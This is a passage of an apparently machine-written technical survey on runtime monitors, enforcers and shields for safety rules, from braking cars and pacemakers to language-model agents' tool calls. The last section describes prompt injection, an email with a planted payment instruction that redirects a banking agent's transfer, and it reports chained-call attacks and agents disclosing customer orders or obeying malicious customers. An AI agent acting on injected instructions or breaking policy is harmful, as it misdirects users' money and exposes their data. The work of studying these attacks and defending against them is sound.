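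Mining does not remove the need for a handwritten rule either. Someone still had to define "unsafe" for the simulator.

### Learning a stack automaton

Inference can also produce visibly pushdown automata. In *Validating Streaming JSON Documents with Learned VPAs*, Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2022) infer them for JSON, a text format in which objects and lists can contain other objects and lists. The automaton can track this nesting with its stack, treating an opening bracket as a call and a closing bracket as a return. A JSON schema specifies which documents are valid, and the paper proves that every schema has an equivalent visibly pushdown automaton.

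Their program learns through queries, an approach that goes back to an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner queries whether particular inputs are valid and builds an automaton that agrees with all the answers. It then submits the automaton to be checked for correctness, and a counterexample starts another round.

The entries of a JSON object may come in any order, and an automaton that accepted every order would be very large, since just ten entries have 3,628,800 possible orders. The learned automaton therefore assumes one fixed order, and a graph computed from its transitions lets the validator accept the others. In *Active Learning of Automata with Resources*, Staquet (2024) reports that this validator takes more time but needs less memory overall than the classical algorithm, which may have to keep the whole document in memory.

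The method works well here because any number of questions can be answered from the schema. For the delegation rule, a person might have to judge thousands of nested traces, unless a program that already implements the rule could judge them. If random testing replaces the question of whether the automaton is correct, it may miss mistakes that appear only in deeply nested inputs.

### Checking an automaton before use

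An automaton from any source should pass five checks before it is used as a monitor. Frehse and colleagues give the example requirement that an engine starter must stay off for at least 120 seconds before it cranks the engine again. Here is a faulty draft of an automaton for this requirement, which starts in the Ready state.

| Row | From | Event | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready | *start* | none | none | Running |
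| 2 | Ready | *stop* | none | none | Ready |
| 3 | Running | *stop* | none | x | Ready |
| 4 | Resting | *start* | x ≥ 120 | none | Running |
| 5 | Resting | *start* | x ≤ 120 | none | ⊥ |
| 6 | Resting | *stop* | none | x | Resting |

The draft fails the determinism test because the guards in rows 4 and 5 both hold at x = 120. The guard in row 5 should be x < 120.

Missing transitions can be found by testing, for each location and event, whether some clock value satisfies none of the guards. Running has no transition for *start*, although a driver may well turn the key twice. The row added for this case leads back to Running without a reset.

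To check whether the violation location is reachable, a search starts at the initial location and keeps adding every location that a transition leads to. In the draft, the search goes from Ready to Running and then stops, because Running leads only back to Ready. The violation location is unreachable, so the draft can never report a violation. Row 3 should lead to Resting.

**A property that forbids everything.** This check starts with all locations except ⊥ and repeatedly removes any location that has no transition to a remaining one. If the initial location is removed, every sufficiently long trace violates the property. The corrected draft passes this check. It would fail if the designer had forgotten rows 1 and 2 and sent every missing case to ⊥, because the first event of any trace would then violate the property.

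**Replay.** Run the automaton on traces whose correct verdict is known, including some at the exact time limit.

| Trace | Correct verdict | Draft after the first four checks |
|---|---|---|
| (*start*, 5)(*stop*, 8)(*start*, 100) | violated | violated, x = 92 |
| (*start*, 5)(*stop*, 8)(*start*, 128) | undecided | undecided, x = 120 |
| (*start*, 5)(*stop*, 8)(*stop*, 100)(*start*, 130) | undecided | violated, x = 30 |

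In the last trace the starter has rested for 122 seconds, but the repeated *stop* restarted the clock. Removing the reset from row 6 fixes this. The other checks could not find this fault because the automaton with the reset is deterministic, complete and able to report violations, even though it checks a different rule.

The searches in the third and fourth checks follow arrows and ignore clock values, so they can accept a path that no run can take. For example, if a designer means to add a latest permitted restart of 1,200 seconds to row 4 but types 12, the guard becomes x ≥ 120 ∧ x ≤ 12. No run can satisfy this guard, but the arrow is still in the diagram. A search with zones detects the problem. Winkler and colleagues describe the same problem for rules about numbers. Suppose a rule requires a value to grow at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If the value reaches 3 without having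 been 2, the rule can no longer be satisfied, but the diagram still shows a path to success. For an automaton with a stack, the second check must cover every possible top symbol, and the search must track which symbols can be on top.

The third check would have rejected the mined rule "true". No check of form could have shown that the words "at contact" were missing from the brake requirement, but replaying a recording of a caliper that moves fast and then touches the disc gently would have exposed the omission.

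### Monitors that estimate risk

Some dangers are hard to describe with sensor signals, and a mined formula may be too simple to capture them. A monitor can instead learn directly from data to estimate the probability of a violation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with hidden Markov models, which describe a system that moves at random between states the monitor cannot observe directly. Because the transition probabilities come from a limited number of runs, the model stores each as an interval, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow.

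Suppose a robot's observations fit two states, one near an obstacle with a collision risk of 0.6 and one far from it with a risk of 0.02. If the probability of the near state is between 0.1 and 0.3, the overall risk is between 0.078 and 0.194. The monitor reports 0.194 and raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.15.

This estimate is never lower than an ideal monitor's with the same observations, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the learned intervals. With the right set of states, the intervals converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, but no finite number of runs guarantees that the intervals contain those values. In a test with two robots, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval version almost never did. On a simulated runway approach with 10,760 states, every method Skurka and colleagues tried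 gave estimates far from the ideal. A version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The test systems were themselves Markov models, so the results don't show how well the method works on a neural controller.

Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, did test neural controllers. Their monitor chooses among up to 15 networks that drive a simulated car, each of which may be best in different conditions. For a controller c and a context ξ, which includes the weather and the distance to the car ahead, it estimates the probability of a violation as

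σ(θ_c · ξ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training fits the weights θ_c by repeatedly simulating the controller-context pair whose estimate is most uncertain. In operation, the monitor picks the controller with the lowest estimate, or a slow fail-safe controller if that estimate is too high. This choice takes about 5 microseconds.

The guarantee bounds regret, which is the largest difference in any context between the violation probability of the chosen controller and that of the best available one. After T training rounds, regret is at most proportional to log(T)/√T, so going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 lowers the bound by a factor of six. This assumes that the formula above describes the true probabilities. Regret also compares the chosen controller only with the available ones, so if all of them drive badly in fog, violations there can be frequent even when regret is zero.

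In one experiment by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, each network had trained on a different narrow set of conditions. Averaging the networks' outputs broke the safety rule in more than half of the runs on a lane-keeping task and in almost 90% on a task with pedestrians and traffic. With up to 30% unnecessary switches to the fail-safe, the success rates reached at most about 80% and 70%, respectively, a large improvement, though a fifth or more of the runs still broke the rule.

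Critics of such monitors can fairly reply that an automaton's verdict follows from the rule and the trace, so anyone can confirm it by replaying the events. One run cannot confirm or refute a risk estimate of 0.194, and the estimate depends on future runs resembling the training data. However, while the braking automaton can prove that a *brake* came too late, it cannot detect that a car is heading for trouble if the car has not broken a rule. The learned monitors also depend on handwritten rules, since both studies use a formal safety specification, one to define the risk and the other to score the training runs.

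An engineer can also combine the two by sending the automaton an event *risky* whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. The automaton then checks the rule that the car must slow down within one second of that event. This check is logical, but the event that starts the clock is still a statistical guess.

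## Changing the controller's output to prevent a violation

An alarm about a missed braking deadline comes too late to protect the pedestrian. To prevent the violation, something has to send *brake* before the deadline if the controller does not.

For rules about distance, the last chance to prevent a violation can come well before the violation itself. Suppose two cars must stay at least 5 metres apart, and each can brake at up to 2 m/s². The front car drives at 10 m/s and the rear car at 20 m/s. If both brake as hard as they can, the front car stops after 10²/(2 · 2) = 25 metres and the rear car after 20²/(2 · 2) = 100 metres. The rear car needs a gap of at least 100 − 25 + 5 = 80 metres when the braking starts. With a gap of 60 metres, the rule still holds and the monitor's verdict is "undecided", but if the front car brakes fully, no command from the rear car's controller can prevent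 a violation.

### Blocking, delaying, replacing and inserting

An enforcer can block, delay or replace the controller's outputs, or insert an output that the controller never sent. Blocking is enough to enforce the ban on accelerating, but to enforce the deadline the enforcer must also be able to replace or insert outputs, because blocking alone cannot produce a *brake*.

Delaying works well for a server that must not receive two requests less than five time units apart. The enforcer holds the later request until five units have passed, and the request is usually still useful then. Many earlier enforcers for timed automata work this way, but *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) argues that they do not suit reactive controllers, which have to respond to their surroundings in every cycle. A pacemaker's pulse, for example, is meant for one phase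 of the heartbeat, and a delayed pulse reaches the heart in another. An enforcer that holds a command until a later one makes it acceptable may also wait forever, because the controller may not send the later command until it observes the effect of the first.

### Soundness and transparency

Suppose that in each tick the controller reads an input x and computes an output y, and the enforcer then releases an output y′, which may equal y. The enforcer's automaton advances on the pair (x, y′), because a replaced command never takes effect.

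An enforcer is sound if the trace it has released can always continue without a violation. It is transparent if it releases y whenever the released trace followed by (x, y) could still continue without a violation. For the braking rule, an enforcer that outputs *brake* in every tick is sound, but it isn't transparent because it also replaces safe commands. Passing every command on would be transparent but unsound.

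The usual definition of transparency is weaker because it protects the controller's outputs only if the controller's whole trace satisfies the property. After a single mistake, the enforcer could change every later command. Pinisetty and colleagues avoid this by comparing each new event with the trace released so far, which includes earlier corrections. They also require the enforcer to release exactly one event per tick and never revise a released event.

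### The braking rule with a two-tick deadline

If each tick lasts a tenth of a second, a limit of two ticks keeps the car within the 0.3-second deadline despite rounding. In each tick the controller now outputs *brake*, *acc* or *hold*, where *hold* keeps the speed constant. After a *ped*, the controller must output *brake* in the same tick or one of the next two, with no *acc* in between.

| Situation after reading the input | Permitted outputs |
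|---|---|
| no pedestrian waiting for a response | *brake*, *hold*, *acc* |
| tick of the detection | *brake*, *hold* |
| one tick later | *brake*, *hold* |
| two ticks later | *brake* |

Here is a run with a controller that fails to respond to the pedestrian.

| Tick | Input | Controller's output | Released output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | *ped* | *acc* | *hold* |
| 41 | none | *acc* | *hold* |
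| 42 | none | *hold* | *brake* |
| 43 | none | *acc* | *acc* |

At tick 42, the enforcer replaces a *hold* that would have been harmless at tick 40. At tick 43, it must let the *acc* through because the rule requires one *brake* and the car has already braked.

If the camera reports the pedestrian in every tick, a new deadline begins in tick 43, and the enforcer keeps releasing *hold*, *hold*, *brake*, so the car brakes in only one tick out of three while driving towards the pedestrian. The enforcer is sound and transparent, so the fault is in the rule, which should require the car to keep braking until the road is clear.

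Soundness and transparency also do not determine which safe output to use as the replacement. In ticks 40 and 41, either *hold* or *brake* would have been safe. Pinisetty and colleagues pick a safe event at random or take the one that differs from the original in the fewest bits. For a car, it makes more sense to rank the outputs by hand, since *brake* may be a better replacement for a mistaken *acc* even if *hold* differs from *acc* in fewer bits.

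### Computing the safe states backwards

A property is enforceable if some permitted output always avoids a violation, whatever the inputs. To check this, an engineer can start from the violation location and work backwards. A state consists of a location and the tick counts of all clocks. There are finitely many states, because the automaton does not have to count beyond the largest constant in its guards. Let δ(q, x, y) be the state that follows q on input x and output y. The computation starts with

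W₀ = all states except those in ⊥

and repeatedly removes states from which the inputs could force a violation:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {q in Wᵢ : for every input x there is an output y with δ(q, x, y) in Wᵢ}.

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The remaining set W contains the safe states, and the property is enforceable if and only if the initial state is in W. During operation, the enforcer permits an output y if δ(q, x, y) is in W and otherwise replaces it with an output that leads to a state in W. Such an output always exists while q is in W, so the automaton never reaches ⊥.

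For the braking rule, *brake* avoids a violation from every state, so no round removes anything. The rule is enforceable, and the permitted outputs are those in the first table above.

### Two rules that cannot both be enforced

Suppose the car also has a sensor that sends the alert *rear* when another vehicle is close behind. To avoid a rear-end collision, a new rule forbids *brake* on the tick of an alert and for the next five ticks. This rule is enforceable on its own, since *hold* never breaks it.

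If *ped* and *rear* arrive in the same tick, the braking rule requires a *brake* within two ticks, but the new rule forbids *brake* for five ticks. The backward computation finds this conflict in three rounds. The states also record how many ticks of the ban remain, but the result is the same for every number of remaining ticks.

| Round | Removed states | Input that forces a violation |
|---|---|---|
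| 1 | the coming tick is the last chance to brake | *rear* |
| 2 | one more tick remains after the coming one | *rear* |
| 3 | no pedestrian is waiting | *ped* and *rear* together |

In round 1, the alert forbids *brake*, and every other output misses the deadline. In round 2, the alert again forbids *brake*, and *hold* leads to a state that round 1 removed. In round 3, *hold* leads to a state that round 2 removed. Round 3 removes the initial state, so the two rules cannot be enforced together.

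Schneider's advice to run several simple automata side by side works for monitors but can fail for enforcers. If one enforcer changes *hold* to *brake* and passes it to another that changes *brake* back to *hold*, each enforces its own rule correctly, but the car still misses the deadline. The engineer has to compute the safe states for both rules at once, using an automaton whose states are pairs of states, one from each original automaton.

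Assuming that no *ped* arrives while the ban is in force can make the rules compatible. The enforcer may then brake whenever a *ped* arrives, but it must do so in the same tick, because an alert could arrive in the next. It must therefore replace a *hold* in that tick, even though the trace could still have continued safely if no alert had come. Whether an output counts as "already safe" thus depends on which inputs the enforcer has to expect. Transparency as Pinisetty and colleagues define it would forbid this replacement, because it depends only on whether some safe continuation exists.

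The assumption is poor because pedestrians do not check for a vehicle behind the car before they step into the road. It is better to decide which danger matters more. If the ban does not apply while a pedestrian is waiting for a response, *brake* is always available when the braking rule requires it, and the combined rule is enforceable without any assumption.

### A pacemaker with an enforcer on both sides

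The 2017 study enforces five rules for a pacemaker, a device that senses the heart's natural beats and sends an electrical pulse when one is missing. The rules are written as discrete timed automata with ticks of one millisecond. One rule forbids pulses to the atria and the ventricles at the same time. Two others limit the time from an atrial beat to the next ventricular beat and from a ventricular beat to the next atrial beat. In both, either beat may be natural or paced. The last two set a minimum and a maximum time between ventricular beats.

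The enforcer edits signals in both directions. In each tick, it

1. reads the heart's signals and replaces them if no output could follow them safely;
2. passes the result to the pacemaker, which it treats as a black box;
3. reads the pacemaker's output and replaces it if it would make a violation unavoidable;
4. releases the final pair and updates its automaton.

An enforcer can usefully edit the controller's inputs. If a driver presses the brake and the cruise-control button together, the enforcer can remove the cruise signal before it reaches the controller. It can also filter out false signals from an attacker. But it cannot change physical events that have already happened. If two natural ventricular beats come too close together, the enforcer can hide the signal of the later beat from the pacemaker, but it cannot undo the beat.

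Pinisetty and colleagues call a property enforceable if an accepting state is reachable from every non-violating state. The definition requires some sequence of inputs and outputs that leads there, but not one for every possible input, so it is weaker than the condition used in the backward computation above.

In automata for deadlines, Pinisetty and colleagues treat a state with an unanswered request as non-accepting, and with this convention the conflicting braking and *rear* rules together satisfy their condition. If a *ped* arrives one tick after an alert, no output can satisfy both rules, so the enforcer deletes the *ped*. The edited trace breaks neither rule, but the pedestrian is still in front of the car. An engineer using this method for a car should therefore specify which inputs the enforcer may edit.

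The experiments measured the running time of the heart model, pacemaker and enforcer on an 800 MHz processor, over 100,000 ticks or 100 seconds of simulated time. The pacemaker was a simple program written from a published specification, not a learned controller.

| Rules enforced | Detailed heart model | Simple heart model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,239 ms | 496 ms |
| One of the five | 0.7% to 1.4% more | 6.6% to 10.1% more |
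| Both atrial–ventricular limits | 4.6% more | 25.0% more |

The percentages differ because the simple heart model takes so little time to run. A single rule adds less than a microsecond per tick with either model. Using two rules at once adds between 1 and 2.5 microseconds, which is more than the sum of what each adds alone. The enforcer is therefore fast enough for a tick of one millisecond, but the study did not report how many violations it prevented.

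The comparison with ordinary timed automata is theoretical, and Pinisetty and colleagues left a measured one for later work. Counting in ticks gives a timing error of less than one millisecond, while the pacemaker's specification allows an error of five. The work to compute an enforcer is proportional to the size of the automaton multiplied by the largest values of all the clocks, whereas the corresponding problem for dense time is PSPACE-complete. This does not prove that ticks are faster in practice, because the product also grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

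### Timed shields as games

With real-valued clocks, there are infinitely many safe states, but an algorithm can still compute them as zones. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a game between the shield and an opponent. The shield chooses outputs and when to send them. The opponent chooses everything else, including the inputs and the controller's outputs. The shield loses if the automaton reaches an error location. The winning region, which corresponds to W, contains the states from which the shield can avoid losing whatever the opponent does. The tool UPPAAL TIGA computes this region and a strategy for staying in it.

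A post-shield sits after the controller and corrects its outputs. Before any fault, it may only copy what the controller does, except in states where waiting any longer would leave the winning region. In the braking example, the system reaches such a state exactly 0.3 seconds after *ped* if the controller has not braked yet. The shield must then act, because it cannot detect whether the controller is about to brake at that instant. An enforcer that works in ticks avoids this problem because it reads the controller's output for the tick before acting.

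A pre-shield runs before the controller and sends it a list of safe actions. During the first 0.3 seconds after *ped*, the list is "brake or wait", and at 0.3 seconds it is "brake". The controller then chooses among the safe actions, since it may have more information about fuel or comfort than the shield. This requires a controller that accepts such a list. A learning agent that selects from a set of actions is easy to adapt, but a component that can't be modified won't work with a pre-shield.

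After a fault, the basic post-shield may produce any safe output and never has to return control. This is a much weaker guarantee than transparency in the pacemaker study. To return control safely, the shield needs the controller's internal location and clock values, which it cannot observe. Bloem and colleagues therefore have the shield run several fault models in parallel, for example one in which the controller wrongly reset a clock and another in which it moved to the wrong location. The shield discards every model that the controller's later outputs contradict, and it returns control once all the remaining models match its own state.

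This guarantee holds only if the controller makes a single mistake that fits one of the fault models and otherwise follows the specification. A program with a faulty memory cell might behave this way, but a neural network has no locations or clocks that correspond to the specification, and it may repeat the same mistake whenever a similar situation arises. The number of fault models can also grow exponentially. For some specifications, recovery is impossible, for example if the system never resets the affected clock.

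### Shields for a learned platoon controller

Bloem and colleagues tested post-shields without guaranteed recovery on learned controllers for a simulated platoon of cars. A reinforcement-learning agent controlled every car except the leader, which changed its acceleration at random. All cars could accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² and drive at up to 20 m/s, the same limits used to calculate the 80-metre gap earlier. The agent earned more reward for keeping the cars closer together, but a distance below 5 metres counted as a crash. Each run ended with a crash or after 2,000 time units.

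| Cars | Crashes without shield | Reward without shield | Reward, shield in operation only | Reward, shield in training and operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded run ended in a crash. The paper reports 1,000 runs per setting in one place and 10,000 in another, but only 1,000 fits its other figures. The ten-car runs lasted 544 time units on average. If 983 of 10,000 runs had crashed, the remaining runs alone would have brought the average above 1,800.

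The number of crashes did not rise steadily with the number of cars, because each platoon size had its own controller and some learned better than others. In the four-car platoon, the shield prevented 13 crashes but reduced the reward by more than a third. The unshielded agent had learned to follow closely because the leader rarely went from full speed to a standstill, but the shield has to prevent a crash even then.

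Agents that trained with the shield earned less reward in every platoon than agents that received it only after training. Bloem and colleagues say this needs more experiments. The agents were small by today's standards, but the shield's guarantee depends on the model of the other cars, not on the size of the controller. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², it makes moves that the game did not allow, and the shield's strategy does not cover them.

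The WiseML framework puts more emphasis on training. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues describe it in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Its monitors check each action that an agent proposes while exploring, and a further monitor switches them on and off depending on the situation. If an action would break a rule, the framework blocks it and penalizes the agent, so the agent can learn to avoid such actions.

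Mallozzi and colleagues tested the framework in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, with ten training runs each with and without it. The framework, which they used only during training, blocked every violation, and agents learned up to 55% faster with it. Its monitors check a proposed action against the current situation and don't compute safe states in advance. This is enough when the agent can always avoid danger by choosing another action at the last step, but a car at 20 m/s can't avoid danger that late.

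### Correcting real-valued signals

The enforcers so far choose from a short list of commands. A controller may instead output a number, such as a charging current, and then the enforcer also has to decide how far to change it. Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, use a logic whose conditions compare real-valued signals with thresholds. One of their rules for a car approaching a red light is

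(v ≤ 30) U[5,10] (v = 0),

which requires the speed v to reach zero at some time between 5 and 10 seconds and not to exceed 30 before then.

The method turns the signal into events. An event occurs when a condition such as v ≤ 30 becomes true or false, and at the start and at the ends of the time interval. A timed transducer, which is a timed automaton with an output on every transition, reads these events. Its output either leaves the signal unchanged or specifies which condition the enforcer has to repair. The enforcer then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest value that satisfies this condition without affecting the others. For example, if the speed v jumps to 34 when v ≤ 30 must hold, the enforcer outputs 30.

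Besides soundness and transparency, Su and colleagues require the corrected signal to be as close as possible to the original. Their enforcer makes the smallest possible correction at each moment, but the corrected signal as a whole is not always the closest possible. Suppose the speed falls to 0.1 at 7 seconds and is back at 12 at 10 seconds, without ever reaching zero. Changing 0.1 to 0 would have been enough. But at 7 seconds the speed could still reach zero later, so the enforcer leaves the value alone. At 10 seconds, the last moment to meet the requirement, it has to change 12 to 0.

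In that correction, the enforcer replaces a 12 with a zero, but a car cannot stop instantly. The guarantee covers only the numbers that the enforcer releases, because the method does not model how the vehicle responds. Another of the paper's examples is a battery charger whose current must stay below 10 between 2 and 10 seconds unless the voltage reaches 4.2 volts first. The guarantee is more convincing there because the number can be a command that the hardware is able to follow.

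A Python prototype took 0.08 to 0.34 milliseconds per signal, for signals with 2 to 20 violations. The test signals came from driving and charging scenarios, not from a learned controller. The method handles only rules in which no temporal operator contains another. This excludes the braking rule, which requires at every moment that a *ped* be followed by a *brake* within a time limit.

### Acting between ticks with a model of motion

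A hybrid automaton also models how physical quantities such as speed and distance change. Each location has equations for these changes and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there. The enforcer can use the equations to predict when an invariant will fail and act at that time, even between two ticks.

The adaptive cruise control in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* has to stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Its enforcer permits acceleration only at distances above 100 metres and requires the car to slow down once the distance drops below 70 metres. In the worked example, the car starts at 36 km/h, 95 metres behind a car driving at a constant 50 km/h. The controller sends one event per second, and the enforcer intervenes four times.

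| Time | Controller's event | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | accelerate | delays it until 1.29 s, when the distance passes 100 m |
| 5.22 s | none | inserts "cruise" as the distance falls below 100 m |
| 9.00 s | accelerate | suppresses it, since the distance is only 79 m |
| 10.67 s | none | inserts "decelerate" as the distance falls below 70 m |

After 15 seconds, the car is 56 metres behind the one in front and still slowing down. Without the enforcer, the same events would have brought it closer than 10 metres.

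An enforcer that could act only at ticks would have had to act at 5 seconds or wait until 6. The difference is small in this example because the car was approaching at about 5.5 m/s, so waiting would have shortened the 100-metre gap by between four and five metres. Acting between ticks matters more when ticks are long or the margin is narrow. The delayed acceleration is less of a problem here than in the earlier enforcers, because this enforcer keeps recomputing the distance and releases the command only when the car's situation permits it.

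The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event on a laptop. That is fast if events arrive once per second, but it would leave little time for anything else in a controller that runs every 10 milliseconds. The method works only for certain kinds of hybrid automata, because no algorithm can decide which states are reachable for hybrid automata in general.

The researchers chose the example's list of faulty events in advance. A real controller would measure a different distance after each intervention and might then send different commands, so the example does not show how the controller and the interventions would affect each other over a longer drive. The researchers also did not test a learned controller or noisy sensors.

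The distance thresholds come from a curve for the highest safe speed v at distance d,

v² = v_f² + 2K(d − 10),

where v_f is the speed of the car in front and K the strongest braking available. This is the calculation from the beginning of the section, solved for speed instead of distance. With K = 6 m/s², the car may drive at about 30 m/s when it is 70 metres behind a car at 50 km/h. On ice it may manage only 1 m/s², and the formula then gives about 18 m/s. An enforcer that still uses 6 would permit speeds from which the car cannot slow down in time if the car in front brakes just as hard. It could detect the error by comparing the predicted distance with the measured one, but by then the car may have left the safe states, and no output is certain to prevent a violation.

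## Monitoring the tool calls of language-model agents

An enforcer can hold a tool call for as long as the check takes, because the call has no effect until some program carries it out. A car, by contrast, keeps moving while its enforcer computes a response. Tool calls also need little conversion into events, and no one has to choose a threshold for whether a call occurred. A call to *send_money* already has a name and labelled arguments, and the software that runs the agent can log both, along with the tool's result.

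One remaining difficulty is that an argument to a tool call can be any string, such as an account number, while an automaton's alphabet is finite. Another is that an enforcer can easily block a call, but blocking does not make the agent take a step that a rule requires.

### Ordinary calls that break a rule together

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent makes the same three tool calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the first run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account that the lookup lists as the supplier's. In the second, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the agent sends the money to an account that appears only in that email.

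A check on the last call alone might compare the amount with a limit, or the tool with a list of permitted tools, and both transfers would pass. To tell them apart, a monitor has to remember what the lookup returned. Attackers already exploit this gap. STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks built from chains of calls that look harmless individually, reports that such chains succeed more than 90% of the time.

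### Checking a call while the model writes it

A language model writes a tool call in short pieces of text called tokens, so a checker can intervene before the call is complete. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which does this. Its rules use predicates such as *Before* and *After*, which relate two tool calls and may refer to their arguments, earlier results and the contents of a database.

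Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into a logical formula. An SMT solver, which searches for values that make such a formula true, then determines whether the trace would still have a permitted continuation after the new call. If not, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and the model generates another call. Backtracking requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully release, so Agent-C requests a whole new call from their models instead.

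Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. Every run with Agent-C followed the policy. A run in the table counts as successful only if the agent completed the task and followed the policy.

| Agent and domain | Followed policy, unguarded | Successful, unguarded | Successful with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
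| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Some of the improvement may come from tasks that the unguarded agents completed in a forbidden way, since those count as failures. The perfect conformance is less surprising given Kamath and colleagues' proof that Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its formal rules, but it remains open whether those rules match the written policy. On 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without the guard and in none with it.

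AgentSpec, a simpler method that applies hand-written rules to calls, had a 38.7% success rate with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. This was slightly higher than Agent-C's rate, but about a fifth of AgentSpec's runs broke the policy.

With Qwen3-32B, tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 without it. Requesting whole new calls also added overhead, raising Qwen3-8B's output on the airline tasks from 415 to 899 tokens per run.

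### A login rule as a safety automaton

One of the retail rules says that the agent may read an order only after identifying the customer. A lookup by email must have succeeded, and the customer it returned must own the order. For a single order, this is a finite safety automaton with three events:

- *login*: a lookup has returned the order's owner;
- *read*: the agent requests the order's details;
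- *other*: anything else happens, including a failed lookup or one that returns a different customer.

| Location | *login* | *read* | *other* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Verified | ⊥ | Unknown |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

In one test, a customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a camera. The agent's only guard was DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy, and the agent disclosed her order without first identifying her. On that trace, the automaton takes the violation transition from Unknown at the first *read*. An enforcer that checks the transition before releasing the call would block the read and keep the automaton in Unknown, so the agent could still identify her and try again.

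This table is not enough to cover every order. The monitor could start a new copy of the automaton whenever an order number appears, but the copy would begin in Unknown and miss any earlier login. It is simpler to store the customer numbers that lookups have returned and compare them with the order's owner at each *read*, but a finite automaton cannot store them if there is no limit on how many there are.

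The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the published formula mentions only the email lookup. Used alone, the formula would block customers who identify themselves by name and postcode. Letting either lookup produce *login* in the automaton fixes this.

### Adding a time limit to an approval

Approvals often expire. Kekatos and colleagues give the rule that an agent may export data only if the user consented at most 24 hours earlier. The automaton for this rule has the same structure as the one for the login rule, plus a clock x that measures hours since the latest consent.

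| From | Event | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | *consent* | none | x | Granted |
| No consent | *export* | none | none | ⊥ |
| Granted | *consent* | none | x | Granted |
| Granted | *export* | x ≤ 24 | none | Granted |
| Granted | *export* | x > 24 | none | ⊥ |

The trace (*consent*, 0)(*export*, 12) is allowed because x is 12 at the export. The trace (*consent*, 0)(*export*, 48) is a violation because x is 48. If the user renews the consent at hour 38, an export at hour 48 is allowed because x is then 10. MonPoly gave the corresponding verdicts for consents that were 12, 48 and 10 hours old. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the logs for these tests themselves, because none of the benchmarks in their other experiments records real times.

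Unlike the braking rule, this one depends on the newest event, so every *consent* must reset x. The rule also needs no timer, since an expired consent does no harm until the agent tries to export something. But the enforcer must check the guard when it releases the call, because the consent may expire while the export waits in a queue.

Another of their rules forbids a third device command within six hours. The monitor needs two clocks, one for each of the last two commands, and compares the older clock with six hours.

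### Holding a finished call

Agents increasingly use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules in English, but nothing enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that turns these rules into formal ones, pauses each call before it runs, and blocks any call that breaks a rule.

In the main example, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera. One skill estimates how the camera moved, and another uses this estimate to find moving objects. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it. In the recorded run, the agent validated only the final output, which passed. Each call was acceptable on its own, but the vehicle's planner would have received results based on an unchecked estimate.

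VIGIL expresses this as a precedence rule, under which a step may use the value x only if an earlier step has validated x. Five other forms cover prohibitions, required responses, responses within a given number of events, conditions on the final result, and actions that are forbidden until something else happens. A language model drafts the rules from the documentation, and it may use only names and values that occur in the run. An SMT solver then decides each rule separately, so no language model takes part in the verdict. If a required response has not yet occurred, VIGIL waits until the end of the run to judge the rule.

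On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. In 216 runs of published skills, it found 34 confirmed violations. One of these was caused by a defect in how NVIDIA's skills fit together, which the maintainer acknowledged. In this second test, Li and colleagues replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged the commands. These figures measure detection, not how often an agent would still finish its task after a block.

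The solver does more work than an automaton would. For a trace of n events, a precedence rule becomes one condition per event, and each condition lists all earlier events, which makes about n²/2 comparisons, or 19,900 for 200 events. If the names in the rule are fixed, an automaton needs one lookup per event. However, the solver can also compare values that nobody listed in advance.

VIGIL reads only tool calls, so a script that deletes files internally appears to it as a single call to run a script.

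### A correct monitor with a poor rule

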